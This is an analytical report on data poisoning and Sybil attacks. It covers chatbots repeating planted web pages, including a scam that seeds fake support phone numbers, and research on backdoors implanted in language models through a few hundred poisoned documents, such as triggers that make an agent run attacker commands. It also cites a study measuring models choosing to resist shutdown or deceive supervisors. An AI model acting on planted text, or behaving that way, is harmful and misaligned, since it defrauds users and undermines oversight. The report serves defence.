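News reports often use "poisoning" both for pages a model was trained on and for pages a chatbot only fetched while answering.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Google's Gemini and other leading chatbots repeated the claim in less than 24 hours. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the article by searching, because a developer could not have collected the page, trained a large model on it and released the result that quickly.

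TechSpot's *PSA* reported that ChatGPT had also recommended copies of the shopping sites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. Someone from Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, suggested that the language model had been "poisoned". But OpenAI removed the sites from its search index, which would not remove anything the model had learned. Russell & Bromley no longer had its own website after another retailer absorbed it, so a customer looking for the brand had few genuine pages to find. This is the small n described in the previous section, though here it resulted from a company's disappearance rather than an obscure subject.

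A search system can also raise r by preferring certain kinds of page. According to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*, the marketing firm Ahrefs asked ChatGPT for recommendations and found that it relied on blogs and online lists about 67% of the time. Of more than 1,000 blog posts it cited, nearly 80% had been updated that year. A preference for recent pages would help an attacker, who can always publish something new. But the figures do not prove that ChatGPT has this preference, because they omit how many of the posts it passed over were equally recent.

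Once the system has fetched a page, very little planted text may be enough to change its answer. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a preprint in which 13 words on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could often turn an AI agent's answer into an advertisement or a scam. The model reads those words as it answers, so the result doesn't show how many words would change a model during training.

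The largest recent case is a fraud campaign known as Dark Sourcery, which researchers made public in September 2026. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* describes it without using that name. The fraudsters publish false customer-service numbers for airlines, banks and travel companies. Someone who asks a chatbot how to cancel a flight may receive one of these numbers and reach a call centre that charges far more than the official fees. According to Kurir's Serbian report *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, researchers who rang some of the numbers reached people who behaved like ordinary support staff, and the conversation could then turn to the caller's payment card.

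The researchers counted 374 affected brands and tens of thousands of planted pages, but the number of victims is unknown. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* points out that the count of brands comes from Vigilance Security, the security company behind the research, and not from an independent survey of the web. The count shows that the method is in use, but not how often an ordinary question leads to a false number.

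Dark Sourcery combines bait with something close to a Sybil attack. Vigilance Security says the method works better when the false information appears on different kinds of site, including university and government sites, forums, social networks and reviews. A search system can mistake the same number on several such sites for independent confirmation. The fraudsters do not need their own domains if they can post on a university's. A rule to trust all university domains therefore extends that trust to anyone who can publish on one, so an auditor should treat sections open to the public as separate sources from the institution's own pages.

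None of these reports shows that a model learned the false numbers in training. IlSoftware.it describes a system that retrieves the pages and uses their contents in its answer. But the pages could enter training data later. Globes reports that archived copies remain available to AI systems after a site deletes the original, and a crawler might collect either version. Whoever investigates a live-search incident should therefore give the list of planted pages to the people who assemble the next training set.

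Several checks can help establish which route a false statement took:

| Check | If the model learned it in training | If live search found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again with search switched off | The statement usually remains | It usually disappears |
| Compare the page's date with the end of data collection | The page must be older | The page can be newer |
| Examine the record of fetched pages | No planted page need appear | The planted page, or a copy, appears |
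| Block the page and all its copies from search | The statement can remain until the developer changes the model | The statement should disappear |

If every page carrying the statement is newer than the training data, the model can't have learned it in training. No other single check is conclusive, because a model may have learned the statement and also found it by searching, or may have learned it from some other site. The tester should also ask the same question many times. According to Globes, OpenAI closed the researchers' report because the findings were "not reproducible", on the grounds that a model's responses vary from one query to the next. This variation makes a single test unreliable, but a tester who repeats the question can measure how often it produces a fraudulent phone number. Even a rate of one in 50 could affect many people at a large service. Google replied that its programme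 for rewarding reports of security flaws did not cover misleading AI-generated information, so an organisation that depends on such a service may have to do its own monitoring.

### Active learners ask about doubtful cases

Labels cost money, so a developer with a large unlabelled collection may use active learning. The developer first trains a model on a small labelled set, then uses it to score the remaining cases. The cases that seem most useful are labelled, and the model is trained again with the new labels. The developer repeats the cycle until the model is accurate enough or the budget runs out.

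A common way to select cases is uncertainty sampling, which picks those where the model's top confidence score is low or its top two scores are close. If a model gives one picture a 51% chance of being an aeroplane and a 49% chance of being a frog, and gives another 98% and 2%, uncertainty sampling selects the first for labelling. This saves money because the model would probably learn little from the second.

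An attacker can predict that uncertainty sampling will select the cases the model is least sure about, so anyone who can add to the unlabelled collection can plant doubtful cases. *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021) notes that poisoned cases usually lie near the boundary between two classes, which makes uncertainty sampling more likely to select them even if the attacker didn't intend it. The attack can work even when the labellers make no mistakes. A poisoned picture can look like an ordinary frog to a person while the model represents it much like a particular aeroplane, and an honest "frog" label then pulls the model towards misclassifying that aeroplane. Planted cases that do no other harm still use up the labelling budget.

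Suppose a collection contains 9,900 honest pictures and 100 planted ones, and the developer can label 500 of them. If the developer labels the pictures the model is uncertain about, and these include all 100 planted pictures and 400 honest ones, the attacker's share grows from 1% of the collection to 20% of the labelled data. In the formula at the start of this section, r is about 25. A developer can estimate r for a real system by using some of the labels on randomly chosen cases. If one source supplies 1% of the random cases and 20% of the uncertain ones, the developer should inspect what it is sending.

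Lin and colleagues tested an active learning method designed to withstand dishonest labellers and poisoned images. It groups similar unlabelled images and picks those least like the images already labelled. After each round, it tests the model on a protected reference sample. If accuracy falls by more than a set amount, three independent labellers re-examine the new batch, and the method discards any image they disagree on. It also trains the model on slightly altered copies of the labelled images.

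The experiment used small pictures of aeroplanes and frogs. Honest labellers made mistakes 5% of the time, and in one test, one labeller out of eleven deliberately called aeroplanes frogs. In that test, a comparison system that chose pictures at random reached about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing between two classes. The new method used about a third of the data and reached 89%, the same as a model trained on the whole set. With no attacker, it needed an average of 572 labels to reach that accuracy, while random selection needed 1,186.

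The collapse of the comparison system is surprisingly severe. If the eleven labellers shared the work equally and half the pictures showed aeroplanes, the dishonest one would have mislabelled fewer than 5% of the pictures. The result may depend on how the researchers assigned the pictures, and it needs repeating before anyone treats it as typical. The new method also differed from random selection in several ways, so the comparison does not show which part of the method gave the protection. The comparison system did not use uncertainty sampling, so the figures do not measure how strongly such sampling draws a system to planted data.

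The re-examination step is less reliable when labellers' mistakes are not independent. If they are independent and each labeller is right 93.91% of the time, the researchers' figure for images of this kind, the chance that at least one of three is right is 1 − (1 − 0.9391)³, or about 99.98%. But three Sybils run by one attacker could all give the same false label, and the system would find no disagreement.

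The study is small and predates today's large models, so its accuracy figures are weak evidence about them. But selecting data by uncertainty gives attackers the same opening whatever the size of the model. The opening also exists wherever a service sends its most uncertain cases to people and trains on their decisions, as when moderators review posts that a filter could not classify.

### Detectors trained on decoys

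A decoy server has no legitimate users, so a security team that trains a detector on the decoy's logs can label every session as an attack. The team then adds sessions from ordinary servers, perhaps in equal numbers, as examples of harmless activity. Attacks make up half of the resulting training data, but they may make up 1% or much less of the sessions on a real server.

This changes what the detector's scores mean. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless sessions, and a pattern occurs in 90 of the attacks and 10 of the harmless sessions. Since 90 of the 100 sessions with that pattern are attacks, a detector correctly calibrated on this data gives the pattern a score of 90%. Now suppose a real server handles 100,000 sessions, of which 1,000 are attacks. The pattern again occurs in 90 of the attacks, but also in 990 (1%) of the 99,000 harmless sessions. Only 90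 of the 1,080 sessions with the pattern are attacks, or about 8%.

The same correction works for any score if the analyst converts probabilities to odds:

correct odds = reported odds × (odds of an attack in use ÷ odds of an attack in training)

Here the reported odds are 9 to 1, the odds in use are 1 to 99, and the odds in training are 1 to 1. The result is 9/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of one in twelve. A team that blocked every session scored at 90% would block eleven harmless ones for each attack.

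The correction assumes that attacks and harmless sessions each look the same in training as in use. Decoys often violate that assumption because they record only the intruders who fall for them. AI Labyrinth has this problem because Cloudflare uses visits to the maze to train its bot detector. The company reasons that no person would follow hidden links four pages deep, so a visitor who does is almost certainly a program. That may make the labels accurate, but Cloudflare shows the maze's links only to visitors it already suspects, so the maze provides no examples of crawlers that avoid suspicion.

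Careful crawlers may also be missing from the maze's data. Cloudflare acknowledged that bots had begun to look for hidden links, which was one reason it built a more realistic maze. If careful crawlers still recognise the maze and leave, the detector learns mainly from careless ones. It may then perform very well on held-out data from the maze but miss the more capable crawlers.

An intruder who recognises a decoy can stay and use only old, well-known methods on it, saving the new ones for real targets. The decoy's log then contains real attacks in misleading proportions, and the detector trained on it gets no examples of the methods that matter most.

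An attacker can instead imitate harmless behaviour on the decoy. In a second invented example, a company's nightly backup accounts for 20 of the 1,000 harmless training sessions and none of the real attacks. An intruder copies the backup's pattern in 180 sessions on the decoy. The team automatically labels these sessions as attacks, and they make up 180 of the 1,000 attack examples. Of the 200 sessions with the backup pattern, 180 are now labelled as attacks, so the detector gives the backup a score of 90%. If the team blocks sessions with that score, it will block its own backups.

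Correcting for base rates would reduce the backup's score only to about 8%, the same as for the suspicious pattern in the first example, although the correct figure is zero. The correction can fix the ratio of attacks to harmless sessions, but it cannot remove false examples from the attack class.

A crawler operator could in principle mislead Cloudflare in a similar way by sending programs that imitate an ordinary browser into the maze. Cloudflare has reported no such attack, but it feeds the maze's records to its models automatically. Any team with a similar arrangement should check new patterns before the detector learns them. The team can look for each pattern in attacks it has confirmed on real servers and in the activity of known legitimate users. If a pattern is common on the decoy and among legitimate users but absent from every confirmed attack, the team should keep it out of the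 training data until someone has examined the sessions.

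## Estimate how much planted data does harm

How much planted data a system can tolerate depends on what it learns. A rating site estimates frequencies, and its error depends mainly on the attacker's share of the sources. A language model can also learn a rare behaviour from a few hundred documents among many millions, so the number of planted documents matters too.

### The smallest error any method can guarantee

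Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, worked out how accurately any method can estimate frequencies when some sources are dishonest. One of their examples was a phone keyboard that learns from millions of users which word usually follows another. No single user supplies enough text to learn this from, people type differently, and a few may try to corrupt the suggestions.

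In their model, each source supplies a batch of k independent samples. An attacker controls a share ε of the sources, sees the honest batches first, and can then send anything. Each honest source draws its samples from a distribution that lies within a total variation distance η of the true one. Qiao and Valiant proved that no method can have a better than even chance of bringing its error below

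2η + ε/√(2k)

even with an unlimited number of sources. The result holds for ε below 1/2 and η below 1/4. The error is the ℓ1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance. When there are only two outcomes, such as satisfied and dissatisfied, an ℓ1 error of 0.071 means that each percentage is off by about 3.5 points.

| Attacker's share ε | Honest variation η | Samples per source k | Smallest ℓ1 error | With two outcomes, each percentage is off by |
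|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.071 | 3.5 points |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 0.007 | 0.35 points |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.107 | 5.4 points |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.104 | 5.2 points |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 100 | 0.057 | 2.9 points |

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. Suppose many buyers each leave one rating, and an attacker controls 10% of the accounts. In the first situation, 46.5% of honest buyers are satisfied and 81.9% of the attacker's ratings are positive. In the second, 53.5% of honest buyers are satisfied and 18.1% of the attacker's ratings are positive. Either way, half of all the ratings are positive. If the site estimates that 50% of honest buyers are satisfied, it is wrong by 3.5 points in both situations, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. More ratings would not help, because they would also split evenly.

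The formula gives a lower bound on the best achievable error, which can be higher. In this example, an even split could also come from a true figure of 44.4% if every planted rating is positive, or 55.6% if every planted rating is negative. The unavoidable error is then 5.6 points rather than 3.5.

Larger batches reduce the error an attacker can cause without being detected. If every buyer rated 100 purchases, the site could look at the spread of the buyers' individual averages as well as the overall percentage. As the number of samples per batch, k, grows, the difference between batches produced by two nearby true values grows roughly in proportion to √k, but the attacker still controls only a share ε of the batches. The largest gap between true values that the attacker can hide therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. This assumes that the samples in a batch are independent, so it doesn't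 hold if a buyer leaves all 100 ratings in one evening while angry.

A system gets this benefit only if it tracks which source supplied which data. With ε = 0.1, a site that simply pools all the ratings can have an ℓ1 error of up to 0.2 for any k, while the floor at k = 100 is 0.007. The section on combining contributions covers methods that come much closer to the floor.

The 2η term does not shrink as k or the number of sources grows. If all the honest sources lean the same way, a defender cannot detect the lean from their data alone. In the third row of the table, honest variation accounts for 0.100 of the 0.107 floor, so halving η would nearly halve the floor, while halving the attacker's share would barely lower it. A defender with large batches should therefore measure η, for instance against a reference sample, before paying for stricter identity checks.

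### Why nothing works once half the sources are false

Suppose 1,000 honest accounts report that 70% of customers are satisfied, and an attacker's 1,000 accounts report 20% just as consistently. Swapping the labels "honest" and "attacker" would leave the data unchanged, so no calculation on the data alone can identify the honest group. Qiao and Valiant point out that this symmetry makes a useful estimate impossible once the attacker's share, ε, reaches one half.

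They mention two approaches that other researchers had proposed for this case. A method can return a short list of perhaps 1/(1 − ε) candidate answers, which is two at ε = 0.5 and five at ε = 0.8. Or the defender can bring in a small amount of verified data. The two work well together, because choosing from a short list takes far less data than estimating the answer without one. If the site checks 20 buyers' purchases and 14 of those buyers are satisfied, a candidate answer of 70% is far more plausible than one of 20%.

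Sybils make it much easier for ε to reach one half, because ε counts sources, not people. The theorem's "unlimited sources" are little help to a site with open registration, since new accounts can raise ε as easily as lower it.

### What an attacker can do without seeing the data

*Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (Beatson, Wang and Liu, 2016) examines whether keeping the dataset and the algorithm secret protects a developer. It considers an attacker who sees neither and knows only the general family to which the true distribution belongs. For instance, the attacker might know that the data are yes-or-no ratings but not what percentage are positive.

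Their "mimic" attack draws planted data from another plausible member of the same family. When ε, here a share of samples, lies between 1/4 and 1/2, the attack reduces n samples to the worth of at most

n · (1 − 2ε)²/ε

With 10,000 ratings, this comes to about 5,300 when 30% are false, 1,000 when 40% are false and 220 when 45% are false. These are upper limits, and Beatson and colleagues note that their bounds may not be tight, so the real loss could be greater. At 40%, the site still has 6,000 genuine ratings but cannot tell which they are. When half are false, the learner may be able to recover both patterns in the data without knowing which is genuine.

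Even a learner who knows exactly how the attacker generates false data suffers some loss. If the outcomes lie in an interval of length one and the attacker adds uniform random noise, the formula becomes n · (1 − ε)²/ε. With 60% noise, 10,000 samples are worth at most about 2,700, even though 4,000 of them are genuine.

Beatson and colleagues also considered people who submit false data to protect their privacy, for example to stop an online service from working out their income or medical history. Some planted data may therefore come from users who mean the system no harm.

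### A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoning a language model takes a fixed percentage of its training text, as researchers usually assumed before October 2025. If it did, poisoning larger models would eventually take an impractical number of documents, because larger models train on more text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set.

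The planted behaviour was a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents no attack succeeded. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect stayed about the same across model sizes, although this share fell by a factor of more than 20.

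Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poison shares from 0.1% to 5% worked about equally well once the model had trained on the same number of poisoned examples. In the other, they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) so that a trigger would make them comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

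This is strong evidence that a dataset can be unsafe even when only a low percentage of it is planted. But it doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to teach a model any behaviour an attacker chooses. The behaviours tested were simple, the largest model is small by today's standards, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

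Clean data can also dilute a fine-tuning backdoor if there are very few poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes models that learned to reply to "Michael" in German while answering other prompts normally. With 100,000 clean examples, one 8-billion-parameter model learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. In other runs, 500 poisoned examples lost much of their effect as the clean data grew, but 1,500 kept working with up to 400,000 clean examples. The drop came when there was less than one poisoned example on average in each batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment. This does not fully explain the drop, because the 1,500 examples still worked at an average of 0.48 per batch.

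More complex behaviours seem to need more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make a computer-operating agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They poisoned only the pretraining text, the general text a model is trained on first, and then trained the model into an agent on clean data. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter model, a poison share of 0.1% produced the command on 20% of the test prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a share of 0.0005%, the command appeared on 1.4%. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the success rate per attempt was lower.

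The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. A similar amount of text therefore planted the simple behaviour reliably but the complex one only occasionally. Still, even a 1.4% rate could be serious for an agent that acts thousands of times a day. The clean training also did not remove the backdoor.

Model size also matters. Hu and colleagues trained three models of different sizes on 100 billion tokens each, with the same poison share and count. For the more effective of two triggers, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. A test on a small model therefore doesn't prove that a larger one trained on the same data will be safe.

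### How many planted items reach the training data

The poison count includes only documents that a model trains on, and many planted pages never reach training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how many false comments on public web pages would be lost before training. They simulated the comments on stored pages to avoid affecting real sites.

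Researchers detected comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use. Of the simulated comments on such pages, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those then passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the data, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comments.

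These estimates come from one public set of filters, and real sites may block many automated comments before they appear. Each developer needs to measure how much planted text survives its own pipeline, for example by running harmless marked text through a private copy. If one party could place a million comments and 0.13% survived, the expected poison count would be 1,300, well above 250. Survival also depends heavily on where the text is placed. Graf and colleagues found that text in automated advertisements was unlikely to reach the training data, because the usual crawlers save a page before the advertisements load.

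Whether planted data survives also depends on its content. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In one test, rewriting removed the poison signal from gibberish, but about two thirds of false claims survived. Rewriting might therefore stop the kind of documents that Souly and colleagues used but let fluent propaganda through.

### How poison affects overall quality

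A poisoned model may also become slightly worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how this general damage grows with the attacker's share of the training tokens. They compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same design, trained for the same time, and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly followed

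Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training, and a was not a whole number.

This is surprising because ordinary smooth theory predicts a = 2. Training leaves a model near a minimum of its error. A small share ε of poison shifts the model by a distance proportional to ε. The error is almost flat near the minimum, so it rises only with the square of that distance. Cutting the poison share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth.

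Halder and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a model learns a good deal from rare, extreme examples. Ignoring these examples loses useful information, but following them gives poison more influence. The best compromise changes with ε, which can produce a fractional exponent. They exactly solved a simple mathematical model in which the chance of an example more extreme than t is t^(−q). The exponent is a = q/(q + 2) when the number of parameters grows in step with the number of samples, and a = 2 − 2/q when samples are far more plentiful than parameters.

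With q = 4, chosen arbitrarily for illustration, the two exponents are 0.67 and 1.5. Cutting the poison share to a tenth would reduce the damage by a factor of about 5 or 32, instead of the 100 predicted by the smooth theory. A developer who relied on that theory would overestimate the benefit of removing most of the poison.

The solved model is a form of linear regression, and its connection to language models is still a hypothesis. The experiments also used larger shares of poisoned data than most backdoor studies. They provide little evidence on whether a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, which a model can have without any visible loss of general ability.

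### The same dose can have very different effects

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed only in its text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, showing AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then asked the models to choose between two actions in 4,174 invented situations. One action followed the intentions of the people in charge, and the other was "misaligned", such as resisting shutdown or deceiving a supervisor.

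| Training data | Misaligned choices on subjects the synthetic documents covered | Misaligned choices on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The two kinds of added text made up the same share of the data and had about the same number of tokens, but one moved the first result by 6 points and the other by 36. Neither share nor count can explain the difference. Ordinary web text may already contain so many stories of dangerous AI that adding more has little effect, but the experiment did not test this. The main comparison also did not vary the amount of added text, so it cannot show whether share or count matters more.

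After all the models went through the same assistant training, the one trained on extra text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. A defender measuring how planted text affects a product should therefore test the finished model as well as the raw one.

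### When count matters and when share matters

One way to reconcile these results is to suppose that the effect of planted data depends on the number of planted examples when honest text never contradicts the planted behaviour, and on their share of the training data when honest text does contradict the planted belief. No experiment described here was designed to test this interpretation.

The idea follows from looking only at text on the matter in question. If m planted documents and h honest ones deal with the same matter, the local share of planted text is

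m/(m + h)

No honest writer uses an attacker's invented trigger phrase, so h is zero and the local share is 100% in a dataset of any size. The attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. If 100,000 honest documents discuss a vaccine, 250 planted documents about it have a local share of 0.25%. If the dataset doubles and its mix of subjects stays the same, that share halves.

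The gibberish experiments fit the first half of this account well, but *Homeopathic Learning* shows a limit to it. Enough clean data weakened a backdoor, even though none of that data contradicted the backdoor.

The second half has less support. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one brand over a rival and measured how much more often the model preferred that brand. Their models were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can work out how many planted tokens each one received. Each row below pairs two models trained on similar amounts of planted text, which made up ten times as large a share of the smaller model's training data.

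| Planted tokens | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 65 million parameters, 0.01% poison: +9.5 points | 709 million, 0.001%: +11.1 points |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 150 million, 0.01%: +16.0 points | 1.3 billion, 0.001%: +11.2 points |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1%: +18.6 points | 709 million, 0.01%: +17.6 points |
| 5 to 6 million | 150 million, 0.1%: +20.1 points | 1.3 billion, 0.01%: +18.7 points |

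The smaller model changed much more than the larger one only in the second row. If share alone determined the effect, it should have done so in every row. The last two rows are weaker evidence, because the effect levels off at around 20 points whatever the dose. At a constant share of 0.001%, the effect grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which saw 20 times as many planted tokens.

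So the number of planted documents seems to matter for opinions too, at least for this kind. But the larger models may have learned more from each document. The clean models also had almost no preference between the brands, so honest text contained little to contradict the planted claims. The effect faded after assistant training, most in the larger models. At 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest about 14%.

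Medical misinformation would be a better test, because honest medical text contradicts it. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025) reported that replacing 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. The models' scores on standard medical tests did not reveal the damage. This suggests that a small overall share of planted data can do harm even where honest text is plentiful, but the overall share doesn't show how much of the text about each medical claim was planted.

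A direct test would keep the model and the planted documents the same and vary only the honest text. One group of models would train on more honest text about the planted claim, and another on the same amount of text about unrelated subjects. If honest text weakens the false belief by contradicting it, the first kind of text should weaken it much more than the second.

Without such a test, a developer should check both the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data on any one topic. If one party could get 1,300 documents into a dataset of a billion, those documents would make up only 0.00013% of the data but would be more than five times the number that planted a simple backdoor. If they were all about one little-known product, they could also outnumber the honest pages about it.

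## Check who counts as a separate source

The cost of an attack, c·n·ε/((1−ε)·w), rises with c, the cost of one more false source. An identity check raises c, but it usually burdens honest users too and may drive some of them away. A good check therefore makes a second identity much more expensive to get than the first.

### Why a system cannot check identities by itself

Douceur imagined a computer that receives messages from strangers over a network. The computer can learn who they are from a trusted agency, from its own tests or from other strangers. He examined what happens without a trusted agency.

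Two strangers can prove directly that they are different parties only by doing something one party could not do alone, so every such test measures a resource. A tester can demand quick replies, ask each identity to store a large amount of unique data, or set a puzzle. In Douceur's puzzle, the tester sends a random number, and the stranger must find other numbers to combine with it so that a scrambling function turns the combination into a result ending in a certain number of binary zeros. The only method is trial and error. Each extra zero doubles the average work, but the tester can check an answer with one calculation.

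The argument then takes four steps:

1. The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass it ρ times (rounded down) and hold that many identities.
2. Everyone must take the test at the same moment. Otherwise an attacker can pass it for one identity, then reuse the same computer for the next, without limit. With storage, the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the data, but honest participants must then give up most of their disk space.
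3. The system might instead admit anyone for whom q accepted identities vouch. But once the attackers hold q identities, these can vouch for any number of false ones.
4. The vouchers must also do their testing at the same time. Otherwise one attacker with ordinary resources can show a different identity to each group of q honest vouchers. With 10,000 honest participants and q = 10, that makes 1,000 identities.

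Resource tests therefore work only if all participants have nearly equal resources, every participant tests all identities simultaneously, and the number of participants required to vouch for an identity exceeds the number of dishonest participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large system. Resources may be very unequal, for example, because an attacker can rent servers by the hour to compete with an honest user's old phone.

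That leaves the trusted authority, which many systems depend on implicitly. One of Douceur's examples is a storage network that identified machines by their internet addresses, and so relied on whoever allocated the addresses. He warned that a change elsewhere can remove this kind of protection, as a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses could have done. An auditor should find out who issues the identifiers a system counts, and whether the issuer limits how many one party can have. As *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out, certification works only if the authority gives each party exactly one identity, and Douceur did not explain how to ensure this.

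The available checks fall into four groups.

| Check | Cost to an attacker | Cost to honest users | Privacy | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee or computation | The same for every identity | The same as for the attacker, and hardest on the poorest | Good for computation, weaker for card payments | Profitable attacks can absorb the cost |
| Verified device or document | A device, a phone number or a convincing forgery | Owning the item and taking time to show it | Poor for documents, varies for devices | Virtual phone numbers, AI-made selfies |
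| Proof of personhood | A real person's help, or a stolen credential | Enrolment, sometimes in person | Good if nobody can trace the credential's use | Loans, sales, thefts, dishonest issuers |
| Trust graph (who knows whom) | Links to honest users | Little for most, but newcomers may look suspicious | The operator must see people's relationships | Honest users who accept strangers |

### Fees, devices and documents

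A fee makes a second identity cost as much as the first. If each identity costs c, n honest users together pay n·c, and an attacker who wants 20% of the identities pays a quarter of that, whatever the fee. In the kettle example, a $10 fee would cost the attacker $2,500 and the honest buyers $10,000. Requiring a purchase works better, because honest reviewers have already bought the kettle and pay nothing extra.

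Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, argue that paid subscriptions burden people with low incomes the most and do not stop the most profitable abuse. Asking for a valid credit card without charging it is no better, because an attacker can use virtual cards.

A manufacturer can build a secret key into each device so a server can tell a real phone from software imitating one. On a traffic map, this would stop one computer from posing as a thousand cars. But the key proves only that the device is genuine, so someone with 50 phones still counts as 50 sources. A hijacked phone also passes the check. Email addresses and phone numbers are even weaker evidence, and Adler and colleagues conclude that even purpose-built security keys are not scarce enough to show that two users are different people.

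Document checks often ask for a selfie with a driving licence. Adler and colleagues note that AI tools can fake such a picture, and that attackers can buy photographs of real people holding their passports. These checks also collect a name and a face, although the system needs to know only that the user is a separate person, and the collected data become a target for thieves. Stronger checks can be expensive for the operator. According to Biometric Update's *Biometrics benchmarks and national ID rollouts show where investment matters*, the British government's contract for face checks in its login service is worth up to £45 million over three years. Other firms handle the documents.

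### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose a credential that proves its holder is a person and reveals nothing else. An issuer, such as a government, first checks that the applicant is real and has not already received one of its credentials. This check needs an offline event, such as an office visit or the issue of a passport, because an AI system cannot appear in person.

The holder then proves to a website that the credential is valid, using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that reveals nothing beyond the statement being proved. The website sees a pseudonym that stays the same whenever that person returns but differs from the one they have on any other site. It can therefore limit each person to one account and keep out anyone it has banned, which would stop churners from returning under new names. Neither the website nor the issuer can follow the person from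 site to site, even if they compare records, so websites also can't use the credential to warn one another about an attacker.

The proposal allows several issuers because a single one would have too much power, so a person can hold one credential from each. By Douceur's rule of thumb, a service that accepts five issuers and can tolerate 20% dishonest identities can tolerate only 4% dishonest people. Accepting fewer issuers would help, but a service that accepted only credentials based on government documents would exclude people who have no official identity document, about 850 million according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite.

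An issuer can also create false credentials for its own use. For example, a government that runs both an issuer and a propaganda campaign could give itself as many credentials as it liked. A service should therefore record how many of its users come from each issuer and investigate sudden increases. Replacing lost credentials is also difficult. If replacement is slow, honest users lose access, but if it is too easy, an issuer may struggle to limit each person to one credential.

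### Personhood schemes in use

The largest scheme that Adler and colleagues list is World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. It scans people's irises with a device called an Orb and gives them a digital credential. In April 2026, a manager at the company behind it said that 18 million people had enrolled and had used their credentials 150 million times, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*. The scheme had only 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, but 18 million is still only about one person in 450 worldwide. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* gives a figure of 450 million, but World was still claiming just over 18 million in October, according to Xataka's *La empresa biométrica de Sam Altman hace su primer gran movimiento*.

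Enrolment may not become much easier soon. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that the app is widely available but that people still need an Orb to prove they are human. Biometric Update reported that, after layoffs in 2026, the company planned to shrink its operations in most markets, concentrate on five countries and charge the apps that use its checks. Infobae's *Sam Altman creador de ChatGPT ahora lanza herramientas para distinguir humanos* (2026) reports that the company launched a package for banks in October but had not announced a price or named a bank that had adopted it.

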